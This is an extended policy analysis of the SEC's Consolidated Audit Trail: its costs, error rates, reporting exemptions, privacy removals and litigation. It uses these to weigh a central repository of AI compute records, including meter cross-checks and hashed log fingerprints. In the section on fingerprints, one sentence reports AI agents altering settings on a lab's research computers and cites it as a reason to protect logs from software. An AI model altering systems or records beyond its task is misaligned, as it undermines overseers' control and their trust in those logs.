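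The SEC reopened the question in its April 2026 review, asking which uses of the data are essential to regulators' jobs and whether the CAT is necessary for them. It also asked whether the CAT is necessary for making policy, a use the industry objects to. SIFMA's *Government in the Dark* calls the use of CAT data in major rulemakings "a very problematic practice". Neither the SEC nor the SROs appear to have published how many searches their staff run, how many people run them, or how many cases would have failed without the CAT, so after 14 years outsiders still have to judge a billion-dollar system by a few press releases.

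Even a full list of cases would be hard to interpret. The spoofing case depended on records of cancelled orders, which a rule could also require brokers to supply on request, so it supports collecting those records at least as much as keeping them in one place. But the case began with staff searching for a pattern before they had anyone to ask about, which a request system could not easily copy. On the public evidence, the ability to search this way is the CAT's clearest advantage, and it matters most when each firm sees only behavior that looks ordinary.

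### How accurate the reports are

A central store can only reveal what firms put into it. The CAT NMS Plan publishes a monthly error rate, which is the number of compliance errors in brokers' reports divided by the number of records processed. The figures below come from its April, July and August 2026 newsletters.

| Month of trading | Stocks | Options |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.4606% | 0.1420% |
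| June 2026 | 0.1789% | 0.2010% |
| July 2026 | 0.0904% | 0.0528% |

These rates are low, and they have come down since the early days. When FINRA CAT began matching stock records between firms in October 2020, A-Team Insight's *The Next CAT Deadline is Here* described a high error rate and firms struggling with the requirements. But July's rate for stocks still means 904 errors per million records, and March's was five times as high. The average also does not show how much an error matters. A wrong account code could hide a manipulator, while many other mistakes would make no difference to an investigation.

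The rate also leaves out errors that the checks cannot catch. An order that no firm reports adds nothing to either number in the calculation. A false report that agrees with all the related records counts as correct. The SEC has asked whether the CAT should have to meet a set error rate, and any such target would have the same limitation.

FINRA fined Goldman Sachs $1.4 million, or about $38 per million events, for inaccurately reporting 36.6 billion order events and for supervising its reporting poorly, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). It was the largest of the 35 trade-reporting cases that FINRA reported in 2025, which together brought about $5.9 million in fines. Instinet, another broker, had earlier agreed to pay $3.8 million in what Katten calls FINRA's first significant case over CAT reporting. These fines are small for a large bank, though the cost of correcting the reports may be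 a stronger incentive. Morton (2026), a retail investor who commented on the SEC's review, also wanted the agency to name the firms behind the monthly errors.

Data that brokers send on request can also be incomplete or wrong. BrokeAndBroker's *Commissioner Peirce Sounds the Alarm About Feeding the SEC's CAT* cites a settlement in which three brokers agreed to pay more than $6 million for sending the SEC incomplete and inaccurate blue-sheet data. Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2025) reports that brokers settled further blue-sheet charges with the SEC and FINRA in December 2024. The main difference is that CAT errors are likely to be noticed sooner. Firms hear about them the next day, but a fault in a broker's blue-sheet software can go unnoticed until the broker uses it to answer a request, and even then the investigator may have nothing to compare the reply with.

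### Two reports of the same event

The CAT's best protection against bad records is two-sided reporting, which requires both the sender and the receiver of an order to report it. If Broker A reports sending an order as route R-2 and Exchange 2 reports accepting it as R-3, neither record has a match. FINRA CAT can't tell from this alone which firm made the mistake, but it knows which two firms to ask.

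This protection covers only the points where an order passes from one firm to another. Only the broker tells the CAT who placed the order, and no other firm reports the steps that happen inside a single broker. Two firms could also agree to file matching false records, although few pairs of brokers and exchanges would have any reason to.

When the SEC asked for comments on dropping the second report, it also asked whether two reports are more accurate than one. That suggests nobody has measured the difference well enough to settle the question.

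### What firms do not have to report

The SEC has excused firms from several kinds of reporting, generally because the information was difficult to capture.

| Exemption | Main reason | What regulators can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken orders and quotes on exchange floors, until July 2030 | Firms objected to the cost of recording speech | Floor brokers' orders, which they also enter electronically |
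| Settings on the connection that carries an order, for the sender | Standard order messages usually omit them, and senders often have no record of them | The receiver's report of the same settings |
| Electronic replies to requests for quotes, if the requester cannot accept them at once | The SEC thought the information was not worth its cost | Later orders that lead to a trade |
| Links between customers' orders and a broker's combined order, until January 2028 | Some brokers' order-taking and trading systems are not connected | The orders themselves, without the link |

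A broker can set up its connection to an exchange so that one instruction, such as not to send orders on to another exchange, applies to every order sent through it. The instruction then never appears in the order messages. In 2023 the SEC excused senders from reporting six of these connection settings for orders sent to exchanges, and in January 2026 it extended the relief to all such settings, whether the order went to an exchange, a private trading venue or another broker. Receivers must still report the settings, so regulators still get the information but can no longer check it against the sender's report.

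The SEC was stricter about speech. The SROs wanted a permanent exemption for it, and some commenters assumed in their cost estimates that everyone trading on a floor would need a full-time employee just for CAT reporting. The SEC replied that firms could surely find a cheaper method, since floor traders already carry electronic devices, and granted a five-year exemption instead.

The CAT is still useful despite these gaps, but they follow a pattern that would probably recur with compute. Firms readily report what their systems already record and ask to be excused from the rest. An operator's billing system records chip-hours, but not whether a customer was training a model or whether a file sent out of the data center contained a partly trained model. Operators would first ask to drop those fields, which are among the ones an investigator would most want.

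### How far this carries over to compute

The CAT is most useful when many firms each hold a small part of the relevant data. Computing power is much more concentrated. Three companies own most of the suitable data centers outside China, and in 2024 at most 15 companies were above the Commerce Department's thresholds. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, several of them from the same developers.

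These counts are old for such a fast-moving field, and the number of companies that could cross 10²⁶ operations has surely grown, though cost still limits it. The run described earlier needs about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Faster chips will lower that price, so more customers will cross a fixed threshold every year. But even with several times as many customers to watch as in 2024, a regulator could still know most of them by name.

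Developers already train models across several sites, but mostly in ways that a regulator could trace without a central store. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model on chips in several of its own data centers, so a single request to Google could have covered the whole run. If a run were split between unrelated operators, a regulator that asked only one of them would miss the rest. There appears to be no public example of a developer splitting a run this way to avoid a legal threshold. That is only weakly reassuring, because few laws have given developers a reason to try and nobody has been collecting the records that would expose it.

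The table compares a regulator that writes to every large operator once a month with one that has a central repository. Its entries are inferences from the examples above, because no government has tried either approach.

| Situation | Monthly requests | Central repository |
|---|---|---|
| One operator hosts the whole run, at one site or several | Finds it | Finds it |
| The developer rents from three large operators under one name | Finds it after adding up the replies | Finds it slightly sooner |
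| The developer rents from them through a consultancy | Probably misses it | May notice similar start dates and sizes |
| The developer rents small pieces from many small operators | Misses it unless it also writes to them | Finds it if all of them must report |
| An operator deletes its records before anyone asks | Misses it | Still has a copy |
| An operator never records the job | Misses it | Misses it |

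A central repository does better than requests in the middle of this list, where the customer is hiding and the operators are honest. Monthly requests would come close if they also went to small operators and covered start dates and job sizes, but the regulator would then be collecting much the same data as a repository. Neither arrangement helps in the last row, where a developer has its own data center and something to conceal.

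### A second witness for computing jobs

A stock order usually passes between two firms that can each report it, but a training run may involve only one firm that can. To catch a run that the operator doesn't report, the regulator needs evidence from someone else, and there are three obvious candidates.

The first is the customer. A developer that rents chips and the operator that supplies them could each report the contract number and the number of chips, much like the two reports of a routed order. If the developer reported renting 10,700 chips and the operator reported nothing, the regulator would know to contact the operator. The check fails if neither side reports, and it is no use when the developer and the operator are the same company.

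A chip seller can help in that case, because even developers with their own data centers usually buy their chips from another company. Suppose the seller's records show 100,000 chips delivered to a site, but the operator's daily reports account for only 80,000. At the speed and utilization used in the earlier examples, the 20,000 unreported chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days. But the seller knows only the first buyer. Chips break, move between sites and change hands, so the operator would have to report those events too, or an honest operator would soon look suspicious. A company that designs its own chips could also have no outside seller, and the regulator would then have to get the records from the manufacturer.

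Electricity meter readings are harder to dispute. If a working chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and an idle one draws 0.3, an operator with 100,000 chips that reports 32,000 of them as idle should be using about 105 megawatts. If the utility's meter shows 140 megawatts, the supposedly idle chips are probably busy. The real figures vary with the hardware, and an inspector would have to measure them at each site. A careful operator would avoid the mismatch by reporting the chips as working for small customers, and the regulator would then have to check whether a sample of those customers existed.

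A regulator could compare any of the three sources of evidence, such as a meter reading, with either a central repository or a reply to a request. The repository makes it practical to do this every week at every site.

### Fingerprints of an operator's logs

An operator can also commit to the contents of its log without handing it over, by sending the regulator a daily hash, a short code computed from the log. If an investigator later asks for the log, the regulator recalculates the hash from the copy the operator provides. If anyone has since changed even one entry, for example from 24,000 chips to 12,000, the hashes will not match.

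The code reveals almost nothing about the log, because nobody can practically run the calculation backward. But if the log is short and predictable, an outsider could guess its possible contents, compute the code for each guess, and see which one matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before computing the code, and keeping that number with the record.

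With one code for the whole day, the operator would have to produce the day's entire log, including the records of customers whom nobody suspects, to prove a single entry. A tree of hashes avoids this. The operator computes a code for each record, then a new code for each pair of codes, and repeats the pairing until only one code is left, which it sends to the regulator. For a day with 1,024 records, the operator can later prove that one of them was in the log by producing the record, its random number and ten other codes. The regulator uses these to recalculate the last code and learns nothing about the other 1,023 records.

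An operator that produces only selected records could also leave out a record it wanted to hide. Consecutive job numbers would help the investigator notice the gap. If the operator produced jobs 411 and 413 for a customer, the investigator could ask it to prove what job 412 was.

OpenAI has reported that AI agents changed settings on its research computers in July 2026, so an operator that holds the only copy of its logs may have to protect them from software as well as from employees. Once a code has reached the regulator, it would expose any later change to the logs, whether a person or software made it. A daily code leaves up to a day in which either could alter a record before the code is sent. An operator could shorten that gap by sending a code every hour.

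Fingerprints cannot restore a log that an operator has deleted, and a regulator cannot search them. If three operators each hosted a third of a run, their fingerprints would look like three unrelated strings of characters, and the regulator could not use them to calculate the run's total compute.

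## What a central repository costs

A year of daily fingerprints from one operator fits in a few kilobytes, but a regulator that wants to search the records needs the records themselves, which someone has to pay to store and process. The SEC badly underestimated this cost for the CAT. In 2016 it expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the SROs' first budget for 2025 was more than four times as high.

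### The budgets

The SROs own the CAT through a company, CAT LLC, which pays FINRA CAT to run the system and also pays for cloud hosting (rented storage and processing power). Most of the figures below come from the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026), the March 27 order that cut the CAT's costs. The last comes from CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026).

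| Estimate or budget | Date | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|
| SEC's estimate of annual running costs | November 2016 | $55.8 million |
| First budget for 2025 | November 2024 | $249 million |
| Revised budget for 2025 | May 2025 | $228 million |
| Second revision for 2025 | November 2025 | $188 million |
| First budget for 2026 | December 2025 | $156 million |
| Revised budget for 2026 | March 2026 | $147 million |

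Published figures for the same year can differ, mostly because they measure different things. Some differ only by rounding. The SEC put the 2025 budget at $249 million in March 2026 and at over $248 million in April. Fees can differ from costs by much more. CAT LLC's *2025 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) lists $241.8 million in revenue, although the company had by then cut its planned spending to about $188 million. It seems to have put the difference into a reserve, which held $155.4 million at the start of 2026. For 2026 the company expects only $15.1 million in fees and plans to take another $131.9 million from the reserve, so the 94 percent drop in fees does not mean that costs fell by that much.

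CAT LLC's December budget for 2026, the *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025), came to $156.4 million. The March budget differs because the company by then expected to pay about $4.4 million less for cloud hosting and $4.5 million less to FINRA CAT.

Cloud hosting is still the largest item in the March budget, at $77.5 million. FINRA CAT's operating fees are $50.3 million, including $21.3 million for the customer database, and legal fees are $8.9 million. Without cloud hosting, the budget would be $69.5 million, which is still more than the SEC's 2016 estimate for the whole system.

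### Building the system and reporting to it

The CAT's annual budgets do not give a total for building it, but the company's accounts allow a rough estimate. CAT LLC had an accumulated deficit of $629.5 million at the end of 2023 (CAT LLC 2026). The SROs had been paying for the system largely with loans, which do not count as income, so the deficit is a fair indication of how much the company had spent. It leaves out software costs that the company had not yet written off and whatever the SROs spent on their own systems. It also includes running costs, which must have been a large part of the total, because the deficit grew by $195.4 million in 2023 alone, more than two years after brokers began reporting.

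Brokers' own spending is harder to estimate. Brokers pay staff and software suppliers to prepare reports and correct errors, and none of this appears in CAT LLC's budget. A change that saves CAT LLC money can therefore raise the total cost if it adds more than that to brokers' spending.

This nearly happened in 2025, when CAT LLC drew up a package of measures to save $70 million to $90 million a year. One measure would have shortened the linkage process from four days to two, saving $6 million to $8 million in cloud fees, but it would have given firms one chance instead of three to correct faulty links within the normal timetable. In the first ten months of 2025, according to the SEC, firms fixed 80 percent of linkage errors in the first round, 12 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third, and fixed most of the rest late. The Financial Information Forum warned that brokers would have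 to hire more staff, and that this would cost them more than the CAT saved. Fifty extra employees at an assumed $150,000 each would have cost $7.5 million, about as much as the expected saving.

CAT LLC left out that measure and the plan to abolish customer codes, and proposed a smaller package worth $55 million to $73 million a year.

### Why the estimate was so wrong

The CAT plan projected about 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion over a year of 252 trading days. The system received 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times as many. Cloud fees hardly changed as the volume grew, according to figures the SEC published for CAT LLC.

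| Year | Events | Cloud fees | Cloud fees per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1.25 |
| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1.10 |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million | $0.88 |

The SEC's 2016 estimate comes to about $3.80 per million records, assuming it counted records roughly as CAT LLC now counts events. By that measure, the CAT is cheaper per record than the SEC expected, even after adding FINRA CAT's fees and the other costs. The SEC's main mistake was in estimating the number of records.

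Options quotes account for much of the growth. One company's stock can have hundreds of options, and market makers may change their prices on all of them whenever the stock moves. SEC staff calculated that the median daily number of published options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, nearly 28 times as many. CAT LLC says that market makers' options quotes make up about 44 percent of the CAT's transaction volume, whereas the SEC's analysis put them at about 80 percent of all events, probably because the two counted differently.

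Volume could rise again, because several exchanges want to stay open longer. The March 2026 budget already includes money to adapt the CAT to trading 23 hours a day, five days a week.

The CAT's rules also required FINRA CAT to do more with each record than most investigations needed. Making provisional links every day, before firms had corrected their errors, cost $2 million to $3 million a year.

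Late reports were much more expensive. When one arrived, FINRA CAT often had to rebuild the order's whole history, including records that other firms had filed on time. According to the SEC, only 0.037 percent of events in the first quarter of 2025, excluding quote-related events from options exchanges, arrived after the correction deadline. A sixth of those triggered a rebuild, and each meant reprocessing about 13 records. Handling late data cost $7.16 million in the six months after this process began, and accounted for more than 18 percent of the CAT's cloud bill in May 2025. If the first quarter was typical, the six-month cost works out at roughly $760 per million rebuilt records, several hundred times the system's average. The comparison is crude because some of the work involved older data, but it shows that requiring every history to be complete can be expensive.

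Storage was another large cost, at 32 to 41 percent of monthly cloud fees in mid-2025. The plan projected that the repository would grow to more than 29 petabytes (29 million gigabytes), but it held an average of 840 petabytes in the second half of 2025. The plan had required six years of data that regulators could search without asking anyone to retrieve it, so old records had to stay in fairly expensive storage. A quarter of the storage bill was for published options quotes, which regulators could get elsewhere.

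The search tools cost less but were also partly redundant. The plan required an online screen with ready-made searches, and tools that let staff write their own queries and download data in bulk. The SEC and the SROs had meanwhile built their own tools that did the same job as the ready-made searches.

### What each saving gave up

The SEC allowed four rounds of cost cuts between December 2024 and March 2026. One of them, the removal of customers' names and addresses in January 2026, should save $7 million to $9 million a year. The table lists CAT LLC's estimates of the annual savings from the main measures in the other three. The amounts for March 2026 are in addition to those for September 2025.

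| Date | Measure | Yearly saving | What regulators lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Stop linking market makers' options quotes; archive old working files | About $30 million in the first year | Linked histories for those quotes; quick access to the files |
| September 2025 | Make provisional links only on request | $2–3 million | Linked data the next evening |
| September 2025 | Archive most records after three years and delete them after five; delete market makers' options quotes after one | $17–23 million | Quick access to years four and five; all of year six |
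| September 2025 | Rebuild histories after late reports only on request | $12.5–17 million | Automatic repair of incomplete histories |
| September 2025 | Remove the ready-made search tools | $2.5–3.5 million | Simple searches for staff without tools of their own |
| March 2026 | Delete most records after three years and options quotes after six months | $6.5–9 million | Years four and five; older quotes |
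| March 2026 | Deliver data later | $1.5–2 million | Up to a day |
| March 2026 | Stop collecting orders that exchanges reject | $0.5 million | A record of what happened to those orders |

The December 2024 measures saved more than the $20 million CAT LLC had first forecast. Most of the later cuts also seem worthwhile. The SROs told the SEC that nobody had used the intermediate working data for regulation in five years, and that they had not used the rejected orders either. Losing the automatic repairs matters somewhat more. FINRA CAT still checks every three months which late records belong to which orders, but investigators have to assemble the linked records themselves or request a full rebuild. CAT LLC wanted to stop even the quarterly check, which would have saved another $1.5 million to $2 million a year. The SEC refused because a few missing links could distort an analysis if they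 were important.

Deleting records after three years is harder to defend. Moving them to cheap storage at that point would have saved $7.2 million to $9.8 million a year, while deleting them saves $8.8 million to $12 million. Regulators gave up two years of data for about $2 million a year, a little over 1 percent of the budget. CAT LLC pointed out that regulators rarely looked that far back. In one of the search tools, only 750 of 38,028 requests between January and November 2025 were for trades more than three years old. But the SEC noted that the time limit for federal securities fraud cases is generally five years, and that older data help investigators find out when misconduct began. Regulators must now download the data before FINRA CAT deletes them, or ask exchanges and brokers for what they need. SIFMA had warned that deletion could shift the cost to brokers, and had suggested cheap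 storage instead.

The March order also added what CAT LLC calls a spending cap, though it sets no limit in dollars. CAT LLC may not add or change functions in a way that materially raises operating costs unless the SEC approves an amendment to the plan or issues an order. The cap exempts changes that keep the system working as before, protect its security or save money. The SROs wanted it because they thought a long series of small requests and new interpretations of the rules had made the CAT more complicated and expensive. Regulators lose some freedom to ask for improvements informally. The cap would not limit the added costs from another surge in options quotes, the kind of growth that pushed costs over the original budget.

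CAT LLC's budgets show its cloud bills falling from $36.4 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $24.1 million in the third, and project $18.7 million for each of the last three quarters of 2026. Some of the decline may be luck, since CAT LLC also mentions lower trading volumes than it had forecast for January. Markets Media's *SEC Cuts Cost of Consolidated Audit Trail* reports that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, called the March order a step in the right direction after "a decade of increasing costs" and said that many more steps remained.

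Even removing features from the Consolidated Audit Trail cost money. FINRA CAT proposed one-time fees of about $135,000 to remove the ready-made search tools and about $225,000 to stop making provisional links every day. Leaving these features out of the original requirements would have been cheaper.

### An illustrative bill for compute records

The CAT offers a rough way to estimate what a central store of compute records would cost. Dividing the first 2025 budget of about $248 million by the 154 trillion events of 2024 gives about $1.60 per million events. Using 2024 figures for both, with the $213.9 million in funding planned in CAT LLC's *2024 Financial and Operating Budget* (2024), gives about $1.40. The difference is too small to affect what follows.

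The table applies the $1.60 rate to job records and to telemetry from 10 million chips, with one type of reading per chip. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, because no government has built a central repository of compute records.

| What operators send | Records a year | Cost at the CAT's rate |
|---|---|---|
| One million job records a day | 365 million | $584 |
| One reading per chip every hour | 88 billion | $140,000 |
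| One reading per chip every minute | 5.3 trillion | $8.4 million |
| One reading per chip every ten seconds | 31.5 trillion | $50 million |
| One reading per chip every second | 315 trillion | $505 million |

The number of job records would have almost no effect on the repository's total cost, which would be well above $584 a year. A billion records a day, a thousand times as many, would still cost less than $600,000 a year. The number could grow as unexpectedly as options quotes did, because AI agents can start large numbers of short jobs automatically.

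Most of the cost would be staff. If the regulator employed 20 engineers, analysts and security staff at an assumed $250,000 each, it would spend $5 million a year, more than 8,000 times the cost of processing the job records. It would also need lawyers and possibly a contractor. The operators might spend more than the regulator. If 50 of them each assigned two people to reporting, at $200,000 a person, they would together spend $20 million. The number of staff would depend mostly on how complicated the rules were, so a standard format that operators could fill in from their billing systems would probably save more money than any reduction in the number of records.

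A reading every second would produce twice as many records as the CAT and, at the CAT's cost per record, would cost about twice as much. That rate is probably too high for telemetry, because FINRA CAT has to check each stock order for errors and link it to other firms' records, whereas a chip reading is a short row of numbers that needs little of this work. At 16 bytes each, 315 trillion readings would take about 5 petabytes, a tiny fraction of what the CAT holds. Storing them for a year at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $1.2 million.

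The true cost would be between $1.2 million and $505 million, depending on what the regulator did with the readings. Archiving them without ever searching them would be fairly cheap. Checking them all every day, joining them to job records and keeping them ready for instant searches would bring the cost much closer to the CAT's. A regulator might want readings of power and network traffic as well as utilization, and each additional type would add 315 trillion records a year.

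### How much detail to collect

On these numbers, an index of weekly totals and a full repository of job records would both be tiny by the CAT's standards, so a regulator can choose between them on grounds other than cost, such as how much they reveal about customers. The regulator also doesn't need to copy the CAT's three-year limit. At one kilobyte each, a million job records a day would take up less than 4 terabytes over ten years. The regulator could afford to keep them for as long as anyone used the models those jobs produced.

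The cost of processing telemetry depends mostly on how often readings are taken. Hourly averages would be enough to estimate how much computation a long training run had used, and they might also show the steady activity typical of training. The invented 70-day run on 24,000 chips would produce about 40 million hourly averages, which would cost $65 to process at the CAT's rate. Readings every second could help an investigator tell training from other work in doubtful cases, but these should be rare, and the operator can keep the per-second readings until someone asks for them.

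Speed affects cost less. CAT LLC found that delaying the data beyond six days would save almost nothing more, because FINRA CAT would still have to process the same number of records. Running the expensive steps only on request saved far more. A compute regulator could likewise total job records automatically every week and do detailed reconstructions only when investigating a particular customer.

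The hardest costs to avoid may come from collecting data that seem useful when officials write the rule. The SEC had reasons for requiring daily provisional links, rejected orders and six years of searchable records. It granted partial or temporary relief, starting with rejected orders in 2020, but did not drop any of the three requirements until 2025 or 2026. A compute regulator could start with the few fields it needs to add up each customer's use and request anything else from operators case by case. If investigators kept asking for the same extra field, the regulator would have evidence that it was worth collecting from everyone.

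## Personal data, trade secrets and the risk of a breach

A regulator doesn't have to pay to process data it never collects, and nobody can steal that data from it. The SEC dropped investors' personal details from the CAT's requirements in stages between 2020 and 2026, mainly because it feared a breach. Records of computing jobs contain little information about private individuals, but they contain business secrets that a breach of a central repository could also expose.

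### How the CAT lost its names

The plan approved in 2016 required brokers to report customers' personal details, including tax numbers, which for most Americans are Social Security numbers. Regulators wanted these details to quickly identify the people behind suspicious trades and reconstruct major market events, according to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026). The CAT has always kept customers' details apart from their trades. A thief would therefore have needed both databases to learn what a named person had bought, but the customer database alone would have been enough for identity theft.

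In the same year, hackers broke into the SEC's own EDGAR system, which companies use to file reports with the agency, through a flaw in the part that accepted test filings. Some of those filings contained real earnings figures that the companies had not yet announced. The SEC disclosed the intrusion only in September 2017. In 2019 it charged a Ukrainian hacker and several traders, alleging that they had traded ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made more than $4 million.

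The SEC found that the hackers had reached the Social Security numbers of only two people, so they had mostly stolen commercial secrets. But the news came less than two months before the exchanges were due to start reporting to the CAT, and it gave opponents reason to question how safe a far larger database would be. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, said the agency would not retrieve sensitive data from the CAT unless it needed the data and believed it could protect them.

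| Date | SEC decision | Customer details that brokers still had to report |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Approves the CAT plan | Names, addresses, full dates of birth, account numbers, tax numbers |
| March 2020 | Drops individuals' tax numbers, full birth dates and account numbers | Individuals' names, addresses and birth years; companies' names, addresses and tax numbers |
| February 2025 | Drops the remaining details for individuals with US tax numbers | The same details for other foreigners and for companies |
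| January 2026 | Drops those too | None of these, only codes made from tax numbers or other identifiers |

The 2020 decision came two years before brokers began reporting customer information, so the CAT never received individuals' tax numbers. In August 2020 the SEC also proposed tighter security rules, and Clayton called data security "an essential pillar of the CAT". The SEC appears never to have adopted the rules, and in 2026 SIFMA was still asking it to return to the proposal.

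On January 17, 2025, Cook, FINRA's chief executive, called for the CAT to stop collecting personal information on retail investors. The SEC granted most of this request less than a month later, saying that attackers had become more sophisticated and that regulators could get the same details from brokers fairly efficiently. The full customer database was then about seven months old.

In March 2025 the SROs asked to extend the relief to everyone else, and the SEC agreed in January 2026. The amended plan also requires CAT LLC to have FINRA CAT delete the customer details it already holds. In April the SEC noted that the SROs were still making the changes. *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs*, a summary by FindKnowDo, describes a further SEC order that replaces the customer database with a smaller one for reference data.

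### The objections and the defense

The American Securities Association, which represents brokers and financial advisers, has led the industry's opposition to collecting personal data. Randall reports that its president, Chris Iacovella, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and warned of threats from hostile governments and warrantless surveillance by investors' own government. The association's members help pay for the CAT, so they also have a financial reason to want a smaller system.

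Other critics object to the collection itself, even if the data were secure. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a nonprofit law group, argues that the government may not gather everyone's trading records first and look for suspects later. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce has long made a similar objection. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told the SEC in 2026 that the CAT's practical value could not outweigh its constitutional problems. Encryption doesn't address this objection, and removing names addresses it only partly, because regulators can still follow one person's trading by code and ask a broker who that person is. The American Securities Association now wants the codes abolished as well.

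The defense rests mostly on the CAT's security rules. The plan requires the SROs and FINRA CAT to give staff access by role, verify each user with more than one factor, encrypt the data and log what users do. Everyone with access must agree to use the data only for surveillance and regulation. Cook wanted the names removed but described the CAT's controls as extensive. There appears to be no public report of a breach of the CAT itself.

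SIFMA complains that nobody has disclosed the CAT's security practices. This secrecy may be sensible, but it keeps experts at banks and brokers from finding weaknesses. The rules reveal one weakness in how downloaded data is protected. When regulators download CAT data, its security depends on their own systems, and the plan requires only that the SROs' security policies be "comparable" to those of the central database. The SEC has asked whether everyone should follow the same policies and whether the plan should control how long downloaded data may be kept. It has also asked how to stop an official from using the CAT to monitor someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". Competitive motives are a particular concern because exchanges are businesses as well as regulators.

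The SROs also defend the CAT on investigative grounds, calling the ability to see one customer's activity across exchanges, brokers and accounts one of its critical innovations. That is a good argument for the customer code, but it was always a weaker one for keeping everyone's name in the database, since investigators need names for only a tiny share of customers.

### A leaked case file

Randall's *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026) describes a report by the SEC's inspector general that gave the American Securities Association new support in July 2026. An SEC employee, since retired, opened the enforcement division's case management system at home, without authorization or any work reason, to look at an active investigation. She wanted to show her adult son that the agency was pursuing the matter, and she left the room while he read the screen. He posted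 a screenshot on X, where it first appeared on May 10, 2025. He also sent people private messages with pictures of the laptop, one of which included the contact details of an SEC employee working on the case. Prosecutors declined to charge either of them.

The leak illustrates a risk that encryption and passwords do little to reduce, since the employee could log in and then let someone else look. She had also opened a second investigation that she had no authority to view, which stricter limits on each user's access might have prevented. The leak came from a system other than the CAT, so it is not direct evidence about the CAT's security.

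The association argues that the CAT is more exposed because so many people can use it, noting that the system must be able to handle at least 3,000 users at once. That is a capacity requirement, though. The number of people who actually search the CAT is not public, and the SEC has asked whether it should be.

### Tax numbers in blue-sheet replies

Personal data left with brokers are still at risk once a regulator asks for them. According to the Financial Information Forum's comments to the SEC, one blue-sheet reply could contain tens or even hundreds of thousands of Social Security numbers in plain text. The forum knows of no rule requiring regulators to encrypt the numbers they store. The replies also link each number to particular trades, which the CAT never did. SIFMA considers the blue sheets much less secure than the CAT.

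The danger comes largely from broad requests. If 40,000 of a broker's customers traded a popular stock in one week, a blue-sheet request for that stock and week would return details of all 40,000, even if an investigator was interested in only one. An investigator who already had that customer's account code from the CAT could get only that customer's details through a manual request to the broker. Removing names from the CAT therefore makes personal data safer if regulators send narrow requests, but could make it less safe if they fall back on the blue sheets.

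A compute regulator could avoid the problem fairly easily. It would ask about a few accounts at a time, and the law could require that replies be encrypted and deleted by a set date. Without a deletion date, officials would build up an unofficial archive of old replies, probably with weaker protection than a database designed for the purpose.

### *Davidson v. Atkins*

In April 2024, the New Civil Liberties Alliance sued the SEC and CAT LLC in federal court in Waco, Texas, on behalf of two investors, Erik Davidson and John Restivo, and the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank. The Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) sets out the constitutional claims. The plaintiffs say that the CAT violates the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, by taking every investor's records without suspecting anyone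 of wrongdoing. They also claim that it denies them due process and violates the First Amendment by revealing to the government what they choose to invest in.

CAT LLC asked the court to dismiss the case in July 2024, in *Defendant Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2024), and opposed the plaintiffs' request for an immediate halt to the CAT. The next month Andrew Vollmer of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, supported the plaintiffs in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Andrew N. Vollmer of the Mercatus Center* (2024).

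In June 2025 the SEC asked the court to pause the case because its planned changes to the CAT might leave nothing to decide, according to Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*. The court granted two six-month pauses. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026) reports that the SEC then sought a third, which the plaintiffs opposed on July 22, 2026. No ruling on that request appears to have been reported. A federal appeals court struck down the CAT's funding order in July 2025 but did not decide whether the CAT itself is lawful.

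The SEC's changes have removed some of what the plaintiffs complained about. The alliance still said in July that regulators can search the data forever, although FINRA CAT may now delete most records after three years. The central complaint remains, because brokers still report every trade and would keep doing so under the SEC's November proposal. A court will therefore probably have to rule eventually, unless the plaintiffs drop the case.

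### What the Supreme Court has allowed

The closest precedent is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records of their customers' transactions and report large cash transactions to the government, and the Supreme Court upheld these duties by six votes to three. It held that making a bank keep records is not a search or seizure if the government needs further legal process to see them. It also found the cash reporting requirement reasonable, at least as far as the banks' own rights were concerned.

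Two of the six justices in the majority, Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun, accepted reports of domestic cash transactions above $10,000 but warned that a significant extension of the reporting would raise substantial constitutional questions. The CAT has no minimum and covers even an order for a single share. A compute repository that recorded only customers above 700,000 chip-hours a year would be much closer to the rule the Court upheld.

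Under the third-party doctrine, people cannot normally expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company, as Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) explains. Investors give their orders to brokers, so for decades the doctrine would have been a strong answer to the claims in *Davidson*.

The Court has since limited the third-party doctrine for location records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they get days or months of a suspect's location data from a phone company. On June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended this to a few hours of location data held by a technology company, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Police had asked Google for data on phones near a particular place. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to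 the Cloud* (2026) reports that the vote was six to three and that the Court rejected the government's argument based on the third-party doctrine.

The New Civil Liberties Alliance argues that the CAT is worse than the search in *Chatrie* because it covers every investor and never stops. The CAT does operate on a larger scale, but the Court was protecting records of people's movements and has not extended that protection to stock orders.

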